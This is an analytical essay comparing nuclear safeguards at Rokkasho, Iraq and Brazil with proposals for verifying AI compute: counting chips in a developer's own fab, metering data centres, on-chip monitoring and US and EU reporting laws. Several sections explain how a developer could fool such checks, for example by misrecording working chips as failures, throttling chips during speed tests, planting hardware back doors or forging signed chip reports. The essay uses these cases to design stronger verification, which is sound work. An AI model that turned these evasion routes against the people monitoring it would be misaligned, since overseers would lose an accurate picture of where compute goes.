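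Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that planners always knew measurement alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity from a plant this large. The IAEA therefore also checks whether the plant is operating as its owner declared. Seals, cameras and tank monitors can reveal someone removing plutonium even when the amount is too small to show up in the material balance. Inspectors can also visit or take samples at short notice, and can analyse waste for elements that would indicate an undeclared change in the process.

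### Whether the other checks are enough

*Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant*, from the environmental group Greenpeace, said that safeguards at Rokkasho would fail to detect the loss of tens of kilograms of plutonium a year, even with frequent material balances. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* cited the US Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory body to Congress, which had written that the IAEA had not shown that it could safeguard large plants, or considered that it might be unable to.

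The IAEA's answer is mainly the additional checks. In June 2004 it also found no sign, in Japan as a whole, of diverted declared material or undeclared nuclear activities, as Nagatani, Asano and colleagues report in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*. But Rokkasho had not processed any spent fuel at the time, so this finding does not address the critics' point about large plants.

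The critics are right about the balance, and 44 kilograms in the favourable case above is within the range they gave. But to remove that much, an operator would also need a route out of the plant that avoided the cameras, detectors and tank monitors, and would have to use it repeatedly for months with inspectors on site. Inspectors can calculate the chance that a balance would reveal a loss, but nobody can do the same for these additional checks, because the chance depends on what the operator tries. The checks also rely partly on the operator's own equipment. Inspectors will be able to judge them better once the plant runs at full output.

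### What carries over to compute

A stock of AI chips is easier to account for than plutonium. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector who correctly counts the chips in a hall has no measurement error. The balance works the same way, with chips made or bought as receipts and chips sold or scrapped as shipments. An inspector could detect a single missing chip if the figure for chips made was right, but that figure is harder to establish when the developer owns the fab.

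Design checks would also be useful in data centres. Inspectors could look for unmetered cables before workers close the floors and walls, and test the meters with known loads. They would need to start early. At Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai, the IAEA had little say in the original design, and Ehinger and Johnson say adding data cables to a finished plant is nearly impossible.

Accounting for what the chips do is much harder. A million H100s running at 34% of their theoretical speed perform about 10²⁸ operations a year. If a verifier could measure that total with a standard error of 1%, as the IAEA assumes for plutonium, the error would be about 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. By the same statistics as for Rokkasho, the verifier could reliably detect undeclared use only if it was at least about 3.3 times that threshold. Estimates based on electricity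 use are far less accurate, because the energy per operation varies so much.

The threshold is also less stable than a significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A verifier would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would require more accurate measurements.

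The largest difference is that computing leaves no material to measure. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, perhaps stuck in a pipe or mixed with waste, and tiny traces can show inspectors where someone handled it. If a camera fails in the plutonium store, inspectors can measure the canisters again. But a chip that spent March on an undeclared training run looks the same in April as one that sat idle. The run may leave logs and a finished model, but the developer can delete the logs and copy the model elsewhere.

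A verifier that lost a month of meter readings might therefore never learn what the chips did in that month. The rules would need to cover that case. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Presuming a violation after every gap in the readings would be harsh, since equipment also fails by accident. Two independent meters on each data hall would make accidental gaps much rarer, and a developer would find it harder to explain why both had failed at once.

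## Iraq and Brazil: undeclared plants and guarded technology

At Rokkasho, inspectors know where the plant is, and they saw the pipes inside before workers closed the cells. Iraq, by contrast, built uranium enrichment plants and never reported them, while Brazil reported its enrichment plant but covered the machines.

### The part of Tuwaitha that inspectors never saw

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors went twice a year to its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. A witness quoted in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* said the IAEA consistently rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary", and that this was true at the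 places it inspected.

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council told Iraq to declare its nuclear programme and gave the IAEA the right to search the whole country. Inspectors learned that Iraq had been enriching uranium at Tarmiya with calutrons, machines that separate isotopes using huge magnets, and was planning a duplicate plant elsewhere. Iraq also had a centrifuge programme, a site for developing the bomb itself and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium, but it had not yet made a weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) counts thirty sites with nuclear activities, only one of which Iraq had declared as holding nuclear material, and puts the programme's staff at about 20,000.

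The inspectors soon found most of the material that Iraq had declared before the war, so a material balance would have revealed very little. Iraq's declaration was mostly correct but badly incomplete. Even in the declared part of Tuwaitha, Iraq had secretly extracted a few grams of plutonium from material it irradiated in an inspected reactor.

Routine inspections missed all this partly because inspectors visited only agreed points at declared sites. Iraq did most of its secret development work in a newer area of Tuwaitha where, the chief inspector said, safeguards inspectors "had never been before". The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason and had never used this power at an undeclared site. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames a general assumption that treaty members would keep their word. He adds that published information and other governments'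 intelligence could have exposed Iraq's intentions in the late 1980s if the IAEA had been able to combine them.

Iraq recovered some uranium from its own phosphate ore and imported the rest from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. It also bought equipment through a large network abroad. Suppliers therefore had records of these sales, but inspectors never saw them.

### How the inspectors found the calutrons

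The first team arrived in May 1991, looking for centrifuges. At Tarmiya they found wrecked buildings that Iraq had stripped of equipment. They also noticed that the site had needed an enormous amount of electricity, delivered through many identical distribution cabinets. This did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers.

Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets. A second team went to the military camp where Iraq had taken the magnets, but guards kept it out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back.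 Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraq admitted to its programme days later.

AI chips are much easier to move than these magnets, so a three-day delay could be even more damaging in a data centre inspection. The power supply is harder to remove, so an inspector who found a 50-megawatt substation beside a supposed warehouse would have the same reason for suspicion as the team at Tarmiya, even if the racks had gone. The search for centrifuges is also a warning to verifiers who know only Nvidia's hardware, because a developer that designs its own chips may build data centres that look unfamiliar.

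### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to countries' safeguards agreements. It addresses the completeness of countries' declarations in several ways.

A country that accepts the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also declare uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotors and calutrons. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit the other declared places and, if they have questions, ask to take samples elsewhere.

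An inspector takes a sample by wiping a cloth over a surface. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes, which can reveal enrichment that a country has not declared. Baute calls this one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification. The IAEA also widely uses commercial satellite images, which became sharp enough for this work in late 1999. Baute found them useful for planning inspections in Iraq, but far from sufficient to tell whether nuclear work was going on.

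He argues that inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is convincing for buildings on a site they already visited, but less so for Tarmiya, because inspectors would still have needed a reason to go there.

The IAEA's later record in Iraq is better evidence that wider access helps. Between November 2002 and March 2003, the agency had stronger powers than the Protocol gives. It made 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its programme. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion reached a similar conclusion.

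According to a summary of the IAEA's reports in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, finding "no indication" of prohibited activity does not prove there is none. However, under the Protocol, the IAEA formally concludes that a country has nothing undeclared once it has evaluated enough evidence. It had done so for 72 countries by the end of 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

For a developer that makes its own chips, the most useful part of the Protocol to copy is the duty to declare equipment manufacture. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes a global registry of chips and tracking of the equipment and components used to make them. If a developer had to declare its chipmaking tools, packaging lines and power plants as well as its data centres, inspectors could check the declarations against each other. A developer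 hiding a data centre would then have to falsify several declarations consistently.

### What Brazil covered up

A Brazilian state company owns the enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Kassenova explains that Brazil's navy designed the plant's centrifuges and leases the technology to the company. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter isotope, uranium-235, concentrates near the centre. Each machine separates only a little, so plants connect many of them with pipes to form cascades. Power stations typically use uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bombs need about 90%, and centrifuges can produce either.

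According to the IAEA's guide to safeguards at enrichment plants, inspectors must be able to detect whether an operator has removed some of the declared uranium, fed in undeclared uranium to make extra fuel, or enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Inspectors therefore enter the cascade hall, sometimes unannounced. They look for undeclared pipes, rearranged connections and extra points where someone could add or withdraw gas, which they can do without knowing how a centrifuge's bearings work.

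Brazil said its centrifuge bearings were secret. Its design used two magnetic bearings where others used one, and officials claimed it was 30% more efficient than the technology in American plants. Critics replied that the European company Urenco had tried the idea and dropped it. In early 2004, Brazil turned inspectors away or let them see little more than uranium arriving and leaving. Panels about two metres high hid the centrifuges. Inspectors wanted a full view, but Brazil reportedly feared that in an unannounced inspection it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts.

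That September, Brazil offered to lower the panels slightly so that inspectors could see the tubes running to and from the centrifuges, according to NotiSur's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004). Three inspectors came in October to see whether they could work under these restrictions. They saw tubes, valves and connections, but not the centrifuges' frames (Dawn, *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant*, 2004). In November the IAEA accepted an arrangement that its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005).

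Squassoni and Fite write in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first four cascades but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA also planned extra surveillance and seals where gas entered and left the cascades.

### How much confidence the compromise gave

Iran Watch's article *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published during the talks, argued that if Brazil shielded the machines, inspectors could only compare the uranium going in with the uranium coming out. It suggested that Brazil really wanted to hide where the design had come from, since a German engineer accused of selling Urenco's blueprints to Iraq had worked in Brazil.

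The final arrangement answers much of the first objection. Inspectors who could see the pipes could look for extra connections, and swipe samples from a cascade hall can reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level. The second objection matters less than it seems, because inspectors did not need to know whether Brazil's reason for secrecy was embarrassing, commercial or both to find out where the uranium went.

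The plant's capacity is a harder problem. Squassoni and Fite report that critics fault centrifuge safeguards in general because the IAEA does not check how much each machine can separate. An operator could therefore understate the plant's capacity and use the surplus to enrich undeclared uranium. Covering the machines makes this harder to notice, so inspectors depend more on the cameras and seals where gas enters and leaves.

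Brazil's plants were also inspected by Argentina, a former nuclear rival with reason to be suspicious. Since the early 1990s, the two countries have inspected each other's plants through a joint agency, ABACC. The agency accepted Brazil's procedures for Resende before the IAEA did, according to EBC (2004), though Argentina also had enrichment technology to protect. By 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections in the two countries, over 350 of them unannounced (Marzo (2025)). The United States and China could consider a similar arrangement for AI, in which each would rely partly on its own inspectors. They would probably need stricter limits on what the inspectors could see, because each would be sending experts into its main competitor's data centres.

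### How treaty inspections reach private companies

Brazil's government could negotiate directly over a state company's plant. Most leading AI developers are private, so a government that signed an agreement would need domestic law to make them comply. The United States already has laws that make private companies comply with two treaties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress applied to American companies in 1998, covers ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons, because some industrial chemicals are also poisons or ingredients for them. Plastics manufacturers use phosgene, for example, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it to the Commerce Department. If a site makes more than 200 tonnes a year, international inspectors can visit, escorted by American officials.

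If the company refuses to let the inspectors in, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection it needs only an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence that the company did anything wrong. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another of cheating and demands access to a particular site. If an American company refused one of these, the government would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

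The law also lets a company seek compensation from the US government if an international inspector wrongfully discloses its confidential business information. It allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

The other treaty is the Additional Protocol, which the United States brought into force in 2009. Companies that make listed nuclear equipment or do certain fuel-cycle research must report that work every year, even if they handle no nuclear material. Inspectors again need consent or an administrative warrant.

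Inspectors may also have to accept managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. A company might cover a machine, lock away documents, switch off computer screens or keep visitors to a fixed route. The Protocol permits these limits for commercial secrets, but they must not stop inspectors from finding out whether the site has undeclared nuclear material or activities.

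The American version also lets the United States exclude activities of "direct national security significance", along with the places and information associated with them. This exception barely weakens the Protocol, because everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the same exception could defeat the purpose. A government could move a forbidden training run to a military data centre, or argue that a developer's defence contracts put its main site off limits. Other countries might demand the same exception. Brazilian officials suggested in 2004 that any protocol they signed would include one.

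An AI agreement would therefore need a narrower rule. It could let a government keep a classified model's purpose secret but still require it to declare the building, count the chips and meter the power.

### The least access that answers the question

A developer may claim secrecy for its chip process, models and training data, often with good reason. If the verifier asks to see everything, the two sides will argue about how much to reveal, as Brazil and the IAEA did for months. It is better to agree first on what the inspector has to find out, then look for the least intrusive way to learn it.

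| Question | Access that could answer it | What the developer could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hall hold the declared chips? | Count the racks, check serial numbers and open a random sample | Chip layout and manufacturing process |
| How fast is a chip that only the developer uses? | Time randomly chosen chips on the verifier's test programs | Circuit design |
| Is a large training run under way in a hall declared for serving users? | Meter the power between the batteries and the chips | Model, data and users' requests |
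| Did a training run proceed as declared? | Re-run random parts of it on a computer that both sides have secured | Model and data, which stay on that computer |
| Did the model pass a required safety test? | Run the test on the actual model, on the same kind of computer | The model's weights, but not the test result |

The second row corresponds to the capacity problem at Resende. A developer could program its chips to run slowly during the test, just as an operator could understate what its centrifuges can do. The verifier should therefore choose the chips itself and compare their speed with their power use and die size, which it can measure without seeing the circuits.

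The checks in the last two rows are much harder than anything at Resende, where panels could hide the secret bearings while inspectors checked the uranium. Checking a rule about the model itself requires someone or something to examine the model. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, so that neither could secretly copy what the other put on them. Nobody has yet built such clusters for this purpose, and until someone does, a developer with valuable models has a reasonable objection to these checks.

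The developer should be able to propose what to keep covered during inspections, but the verifier must decide whether it can still check what it needs to. The October visit to Resende tested this in practice before the plant started work. Brazil wanted to begin enriching uranium and needed an inspection arrangement first, so it had a reason to compromise. A government could create the same incentive by requiring a developer to agree on access before it switches on a new data centre or fab.

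## Counting chips inside a developer's own fab

Researchers have proposed monitoring chip factories since at least 2023, mostly with TSMC in mind. TSMC's chips pass through several companies on their way to a data centre, and the companies on both sides of each handover keep a record of it. Terafab would have few such handovers because it would do nearly everything on one site. Inspectors there would have to count chips at the points where the chips would otherwise have passed from one company to another.

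### From a chip directory to a draft treaty

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the part of a model they are working on. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips against the developer's account of its training. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that checking about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run well above 10²⁶ operations.

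Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit also wanted a directory of every AI chip and its owner, starting in the fab. Fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023, and cameras could watch their key machines continuously. A chain of custody would then cover the wafers and chips, and the last holder would be answerable for any that went missing. When a developer does every step in its own plant, it is always the last holder, so this rule does little to show where the chips disappeared.

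The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty and describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s only in declared, monitored data centres.

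To enforce this, a technical body would track every new AI chip from the fab to its installation in one of those data centres. It would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then testing, packaging and assembly. Any fab it could not track would have to stop making AI chips until it accepted adequate monitoring. The coalition could also cap yearly output, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

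Another clause would affect developers even sooner if they want their own fabs. The coalition's whole executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree to any sale of chipmaking tools. SpaceX would therefore need Beijing's consent to equip Terafab.

Scher and colleagues think the tracking is feasible because, by their estimate, only two or three plants make most AI chips. They also expect inspectors to tell AI chips from phone chips easily, because AI chips have a large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices.

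### How ready the methods are

Researchers at the same institute have twice rated the methods for monitoring fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon governments could have each method working. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates only the methods' technological readiness.

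| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting undeclared fabs | High, under 1 year | High |
| Inspecting and monitoring fabs | High, under 1 year | Medium |
| Tracking or controlling tools and materials | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |
| Giving each chip a secure identity | High, 1–3 years | – |
| Tamper-resistant hardware that monitors a chip's work | Medium, 2–5 years | Low, for checking that new chips contain it |
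| Confirming that a fab has shut down | – | High |

The two ratings for fab inspection conflict less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that there are no major technological hurdles, and they assume governments as determined as the United States was after the 2001 terrorist attacks. Barnett and colleagues use "medium" to mean that implementing the method would take significant effort. Inspectors and cameras already exist, but somebody would have to organise them into an accounting system that works in a busy fab.

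Neither set of ratings is strong evidence. Scher and Thiergart call their estimates quick and say they have low confidence in most of them. Aaron Scher worked on both papers, so agreement between the ratings is not independent confirmation.

### Where to count

A fab buys blank wafers and spends months building circuits on them. It tests the chips before cutting them from the wafer. Those that pass go on to packaging, which attaches their memory. After a final test, the chips go into servers.

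An inspector could count at each of these stages and compare the result with a second figure, preferably one from outside the company.

| Stage | What the inspector counts | Figure to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers arrive | Sealed boxes at the loading dock | The wafer supplier's delivery records |
| Production starts | Wafers entering the first lithography machine | Wafers delivered, minus those still in store |
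| Production ends | Wafers reaching the test machines, and broken ones | Wafers started, minus those still in progress |
| Testing | Chips on each wafer, and the identity written into each | The number of chips in the printed pattern |
| Cutting | Chips removed from each cut wafer | Chips left behind |
| Scrapping | Failed chips, while inspectors watch their destruction | Chips printed, minus chips removed for packaging |
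| Packaging | Memory stacks, base plates and finished packages | Delivery records from the suppliers of memory and base plates |
| Installation | Identities of randomly chosen chips in the data centre | The inspector's own copy of the test records |

The count of blank wafers sets only a rough limit on the number of chips made, because fabs also use blanks to test their machines and can polish them for reuse. Later counts can be exact because every finished wafer of a given design has the same number of chips, whether or not they work.

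Cutting is a particularly good stage for counting chips. The cut chips stay on a sheet of adhesive film until a machine lifts off the ones that passed testing. The failed chips stay in place, so an inspector can count the working chips by counting the gaps, without knowing why any chip failed.

If the fab also makes chips for cars, the developer might pass off wafers of AI chips as car chips. To prevent this, inspectors could record which masks each lithography machine uses. Masks are the stencils for the circuit pattern, and every design needs its own set. The inspectors could also look at a few wafers under a microscope.

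### What two points of yield can hide

Suppose a developer's fab processes 20,000 wafers a month with 60 large AI chips on each, for a total of 1.2 million chips. The developer reports a yield of 70%, or 840,000 working chips. The actual yield is 72%, and the developer records the extra 24,000 working chips as failures and keeps them for a secret project.

The draft treaty credits an H100 with 989 trillion operations per second. If the hidden chips are as fast and run at 40% of that speed, in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) they perform:

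24,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

They would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 hours. The threshold in Biden's 2023 order was a hundred times higher. If the developer hid another 24,000 chips every month, and each batch went into use the month after the fab made it, the secret project would also pass that threshold in its fourth month. After a year it would have 288,000 chips.

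Inspectors might try to catch this by estimating the yield themselves. If fatal defects fall at random, a yield of 70% implies an average of about 21.4 of them across the 60 chips on each wafer, and a yield of 72% implies 19.7. To tell these yields apart, the inspectors would have to know the defect rate to within 8%, even as the plant's engineers constantly try to reduce it.

Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, note that designers usually reduce this kind of variation to a single estimate. The developer also has some freedom to decide what counts as a failure, because large chips often have spare circuits and can work with a few faulty ones. Even an estimate accurate to half a percentage point would allow the developer to hide 6,000 chips a month.

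### Counting the failures instead

Inspectors do not need to know the yield if they can account for every chip, working or not. The developer's declaration for the month might look like this:

820,000 installed + 8,000 in stock + 12,000 destroyed after packaging + 360,000 destroyed after cutting = 1,200,000

If the developer has hidden 24,000 of these chips, it has only 336,000 failures left to destroy after cutting. The total is then 24,000 too low, whatever the true yield was.

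This works only if inspectors watch the destruction. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule, under which broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. The treaty also bans the sale of parts from scrapped chips without permission. The developer might still try to make up the shortfall with worthless silicon, such as chips from an undeclared test wafer. Inspectors should therefore seal the films after cutting and examine some of the chips before they are destroyed.

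Inspectors can also count memory. If each chip needs eight stacks of HBM, as Huawei's 910C does, the 24,000 hidden chips need 192,000 stacks. As long as a developer buys its memory, the supplier's invoices would record the delivery of these stacks, and inspectors could ask where they went. If Terafab makes its own memory, as planned, inspectors would need a separate balance for the memory plant. Counting HBM also fails for chips that work without it, such as Huawei's 950PR, but inspectors could still count base plates and finished packages.

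Checking vehicles as they leave the fab would be a poor substitute for these counts. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a missile. But a month's worth of bare chips, 24,000 at 800 square millimetres each, weighs only about 35 kilograms and takes up 15 litres, so a developer could take them out in a car. It would still need somewhere to package the chips and about 24 megawatts to run them, which would give inspectors another chance to find them.

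### Serial numbers and who writes them

Modern chips already carry an identifier that inspectors could use. nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, explains that fabs write it into the silicon during wafer testing by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore. The identifier typically gives the production batch, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. A cheat would have to open the package and rebuild part of the circuit to change the identifier to a chosen value.

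If the fab recorded a chip as destroyed and an inspector finds it in a data centre, the record is false. If the developer mixed its 24,000 hidden chips with the 820,000 declared ones, inspectors who read the identities of 104 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden chip. If the hidden chips were in another building, the sample would include none of them, but the balance would still show a shortfall.

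Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against someone determined to cheat. They suggest a secret key inside each chip, or a test that detects the tiny physical differences between chips.

nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish a hash of its records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no chip identities. It would protect the records against later changes, but not against false entries made at the start. A footnote calls that second possibility "somewhat contrived", because somebody would have to put pressure on TSMC early on without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing.

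A developer that owns the fab could leave chips off its records without having to pressure anyone else. It could publish a valid hash of a list that left out 24,000 chips. Inspectors therefore need their own copy of the test machines' output, taken as the machines produce it. A hash would still be useful, because it would commit the developer to its figures before the developer saw the inspectors' figures.

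### Chips that report on their own maker

Inspectors with a complete count know how many chips a developer has, but not what the chips are doing. Several proposals would monitor this through features inside the chips, such as Shavit's saved copies or a counter of operations. Shavit recognised that a chipmaker and a chip owner might collude on software with a hidden way to switch off the logging. A developer that makes its own chips could do this without an outside partner.

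Inspectors could start by reviewing the design. Shavit recommends open designs for a chip's root of trust, the small block that checks its software and protects its secret keys, so that outsiders can look for back doors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use an open design called Caliptra. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari, and circuits elsewhere on a chip could bypass a root of trust that has no back doors itself.

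*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that the chip design software companies Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens work with inspectors to prevent forbidden uses of their tools, and that fabs such as TSMC help monitor what they make. The proposal is meant to enforce limits on research into better AI chips, but the software companies could also tell inspectors who is designing a new chip. If the developer owns the fab, only the software companies are independent of the developer.

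The finished chip might also differ from the design that inspectors approved. Scher and Thiergart propose testing a few randomly selected chips. In a teardown, engineers strip a chip layer by layer, photograph the circuits, and compare the pictures with the design. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem.

A single teardown could reveal a back door that every chip shared, but a developer could put it only in the chips it planned to misuse. If those were 24,000 out of 820,000, inspectors would have to take apart 101 chips for a 95% chance of including one. Destroying 101 chips is affordable, but checking 80 billion transistors on each is a huge task. Infrared cameras can image a chip through its back without damaging it. They show blocks of circuitry rather than single transistors, so inspectors could use them to check that many chips resemble the few they have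 taken apart. Inspectors should choose the chips from the data centre, because the fab could set aside chips without the back door for them.

Even a chip that matches its design can produce worthless reports if the developer kept a copy of the chip's secret key. The developer could then write false reports on any computer and sign them as if they came from the chip. To prevent this, the chip would have to generate the key itself, with no way for the fab to read it out.

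Ansari argues that hardware for AI oversight should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear seals do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. This standard is sensible for chips that a dishonest company buys from an honest manufacturer. It helps less when the developer builds a back door into the chip in its own fab, because nobody has tampered with the finished chip.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

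Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by using monitoring devices that the developer did not make. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips. They describe alternatives, including network taps, which record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Both sides would examine the devices before installing them.

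Scher and Thiergart describe a more powerful version, in which a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box. The processor monitors the chip's work, and the box destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. They estimate that a version that checks a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, plus a year to make enough units and fit them to existing chips. The processor can be much simpler and slower than an AI chip, so it would not have to come from an advanced fab. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the processor, but a simple processor is far easier to check than an AI chip.

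These devices are not ready either. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work. Inspectors who relied on the devices would also need the fab's chip count to learn whether any chips had never reached a declared data centre.

### Cost, secrets and power

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. According to the article, this is expensive, open to abuse and difficult with millions of chips.

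The cost of inspecting AI chips looks small compared with their value. Scher and colleagues priced 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 820,000 chips the example fab installs each month would be worth about $300 billion a year. If the fab needed 200 inspectors at $300,000 each, they would cost $60 million, or 0.02% of the chips' value. Checking chips after installation would take more people. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ operations. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

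Delays could cost the developer more than inspectors would. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. If the developer could give notice only when the chips were finished, it would always have about $12 billion worth of them waiting. It could avoid most of this delay by using its production schedule to give notice before the chips are finished.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Inspectors who watch the destruction of every failed chip learn the fab's exact yield, which chipmakers guard closely. Every additional person with access also raises the risk of theft. nacicankaya reports that in August 2025 Taiwan detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country review chip designs under strict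 security.

Counting chips requires much less access than a design review. Inspectors can work at the loading dock, the test machines, the cutting and packaging lines and the place where the fab destroys its rejects. They need to identify masks and watch one lithography step, but not see the recipes for building the circuits. A developer that sells no chips also has less reason to hide its yield, because it has no customers who could use the figure to negotiate lower prices. Foreign inspectors would still learn how many chips the country could make, which its government might consider a military secret.

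Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their treaty for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build superintelligent AI and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To limit misuse, they also suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Their main argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, and it does not show that the treaty needs every power it creates.

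An inspectorate that only counts chips has little control over anyone. It would have far more if it could also cap a fab's output, veto its tool purchases or switch off chips remotely, all of which the draft would allow. When a monitoring system can also enforce rules, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A government could also adopt the chip count without these other powers and let a court decide what should happen when 24,000 chips are missing.

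## Laws that put reporting and audit duties on the developer itself

Inspectors would need legal authority to count chips in a private fab. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws that put duties directly on AI developers, so a company can't avoid those duties by making its own chips or electricity. Legislators wrote these laws to reduce the risk of an AI model causing a catastrophe, and the three state laws require much less information about computing power than Biden's 2023 executive order did.

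### The four laws

California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company therefore cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

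A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It must report serious incidents as well.

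New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a duty to register. Illinois also requires registration and is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client alert from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer must also keep a file on the model, including the operations, time and energy used in training, and hand it over on request. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that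 it meets the duty to document its models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
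| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | Emergency management agency and attorney general, plus private auditors | The Commission's AI Office |
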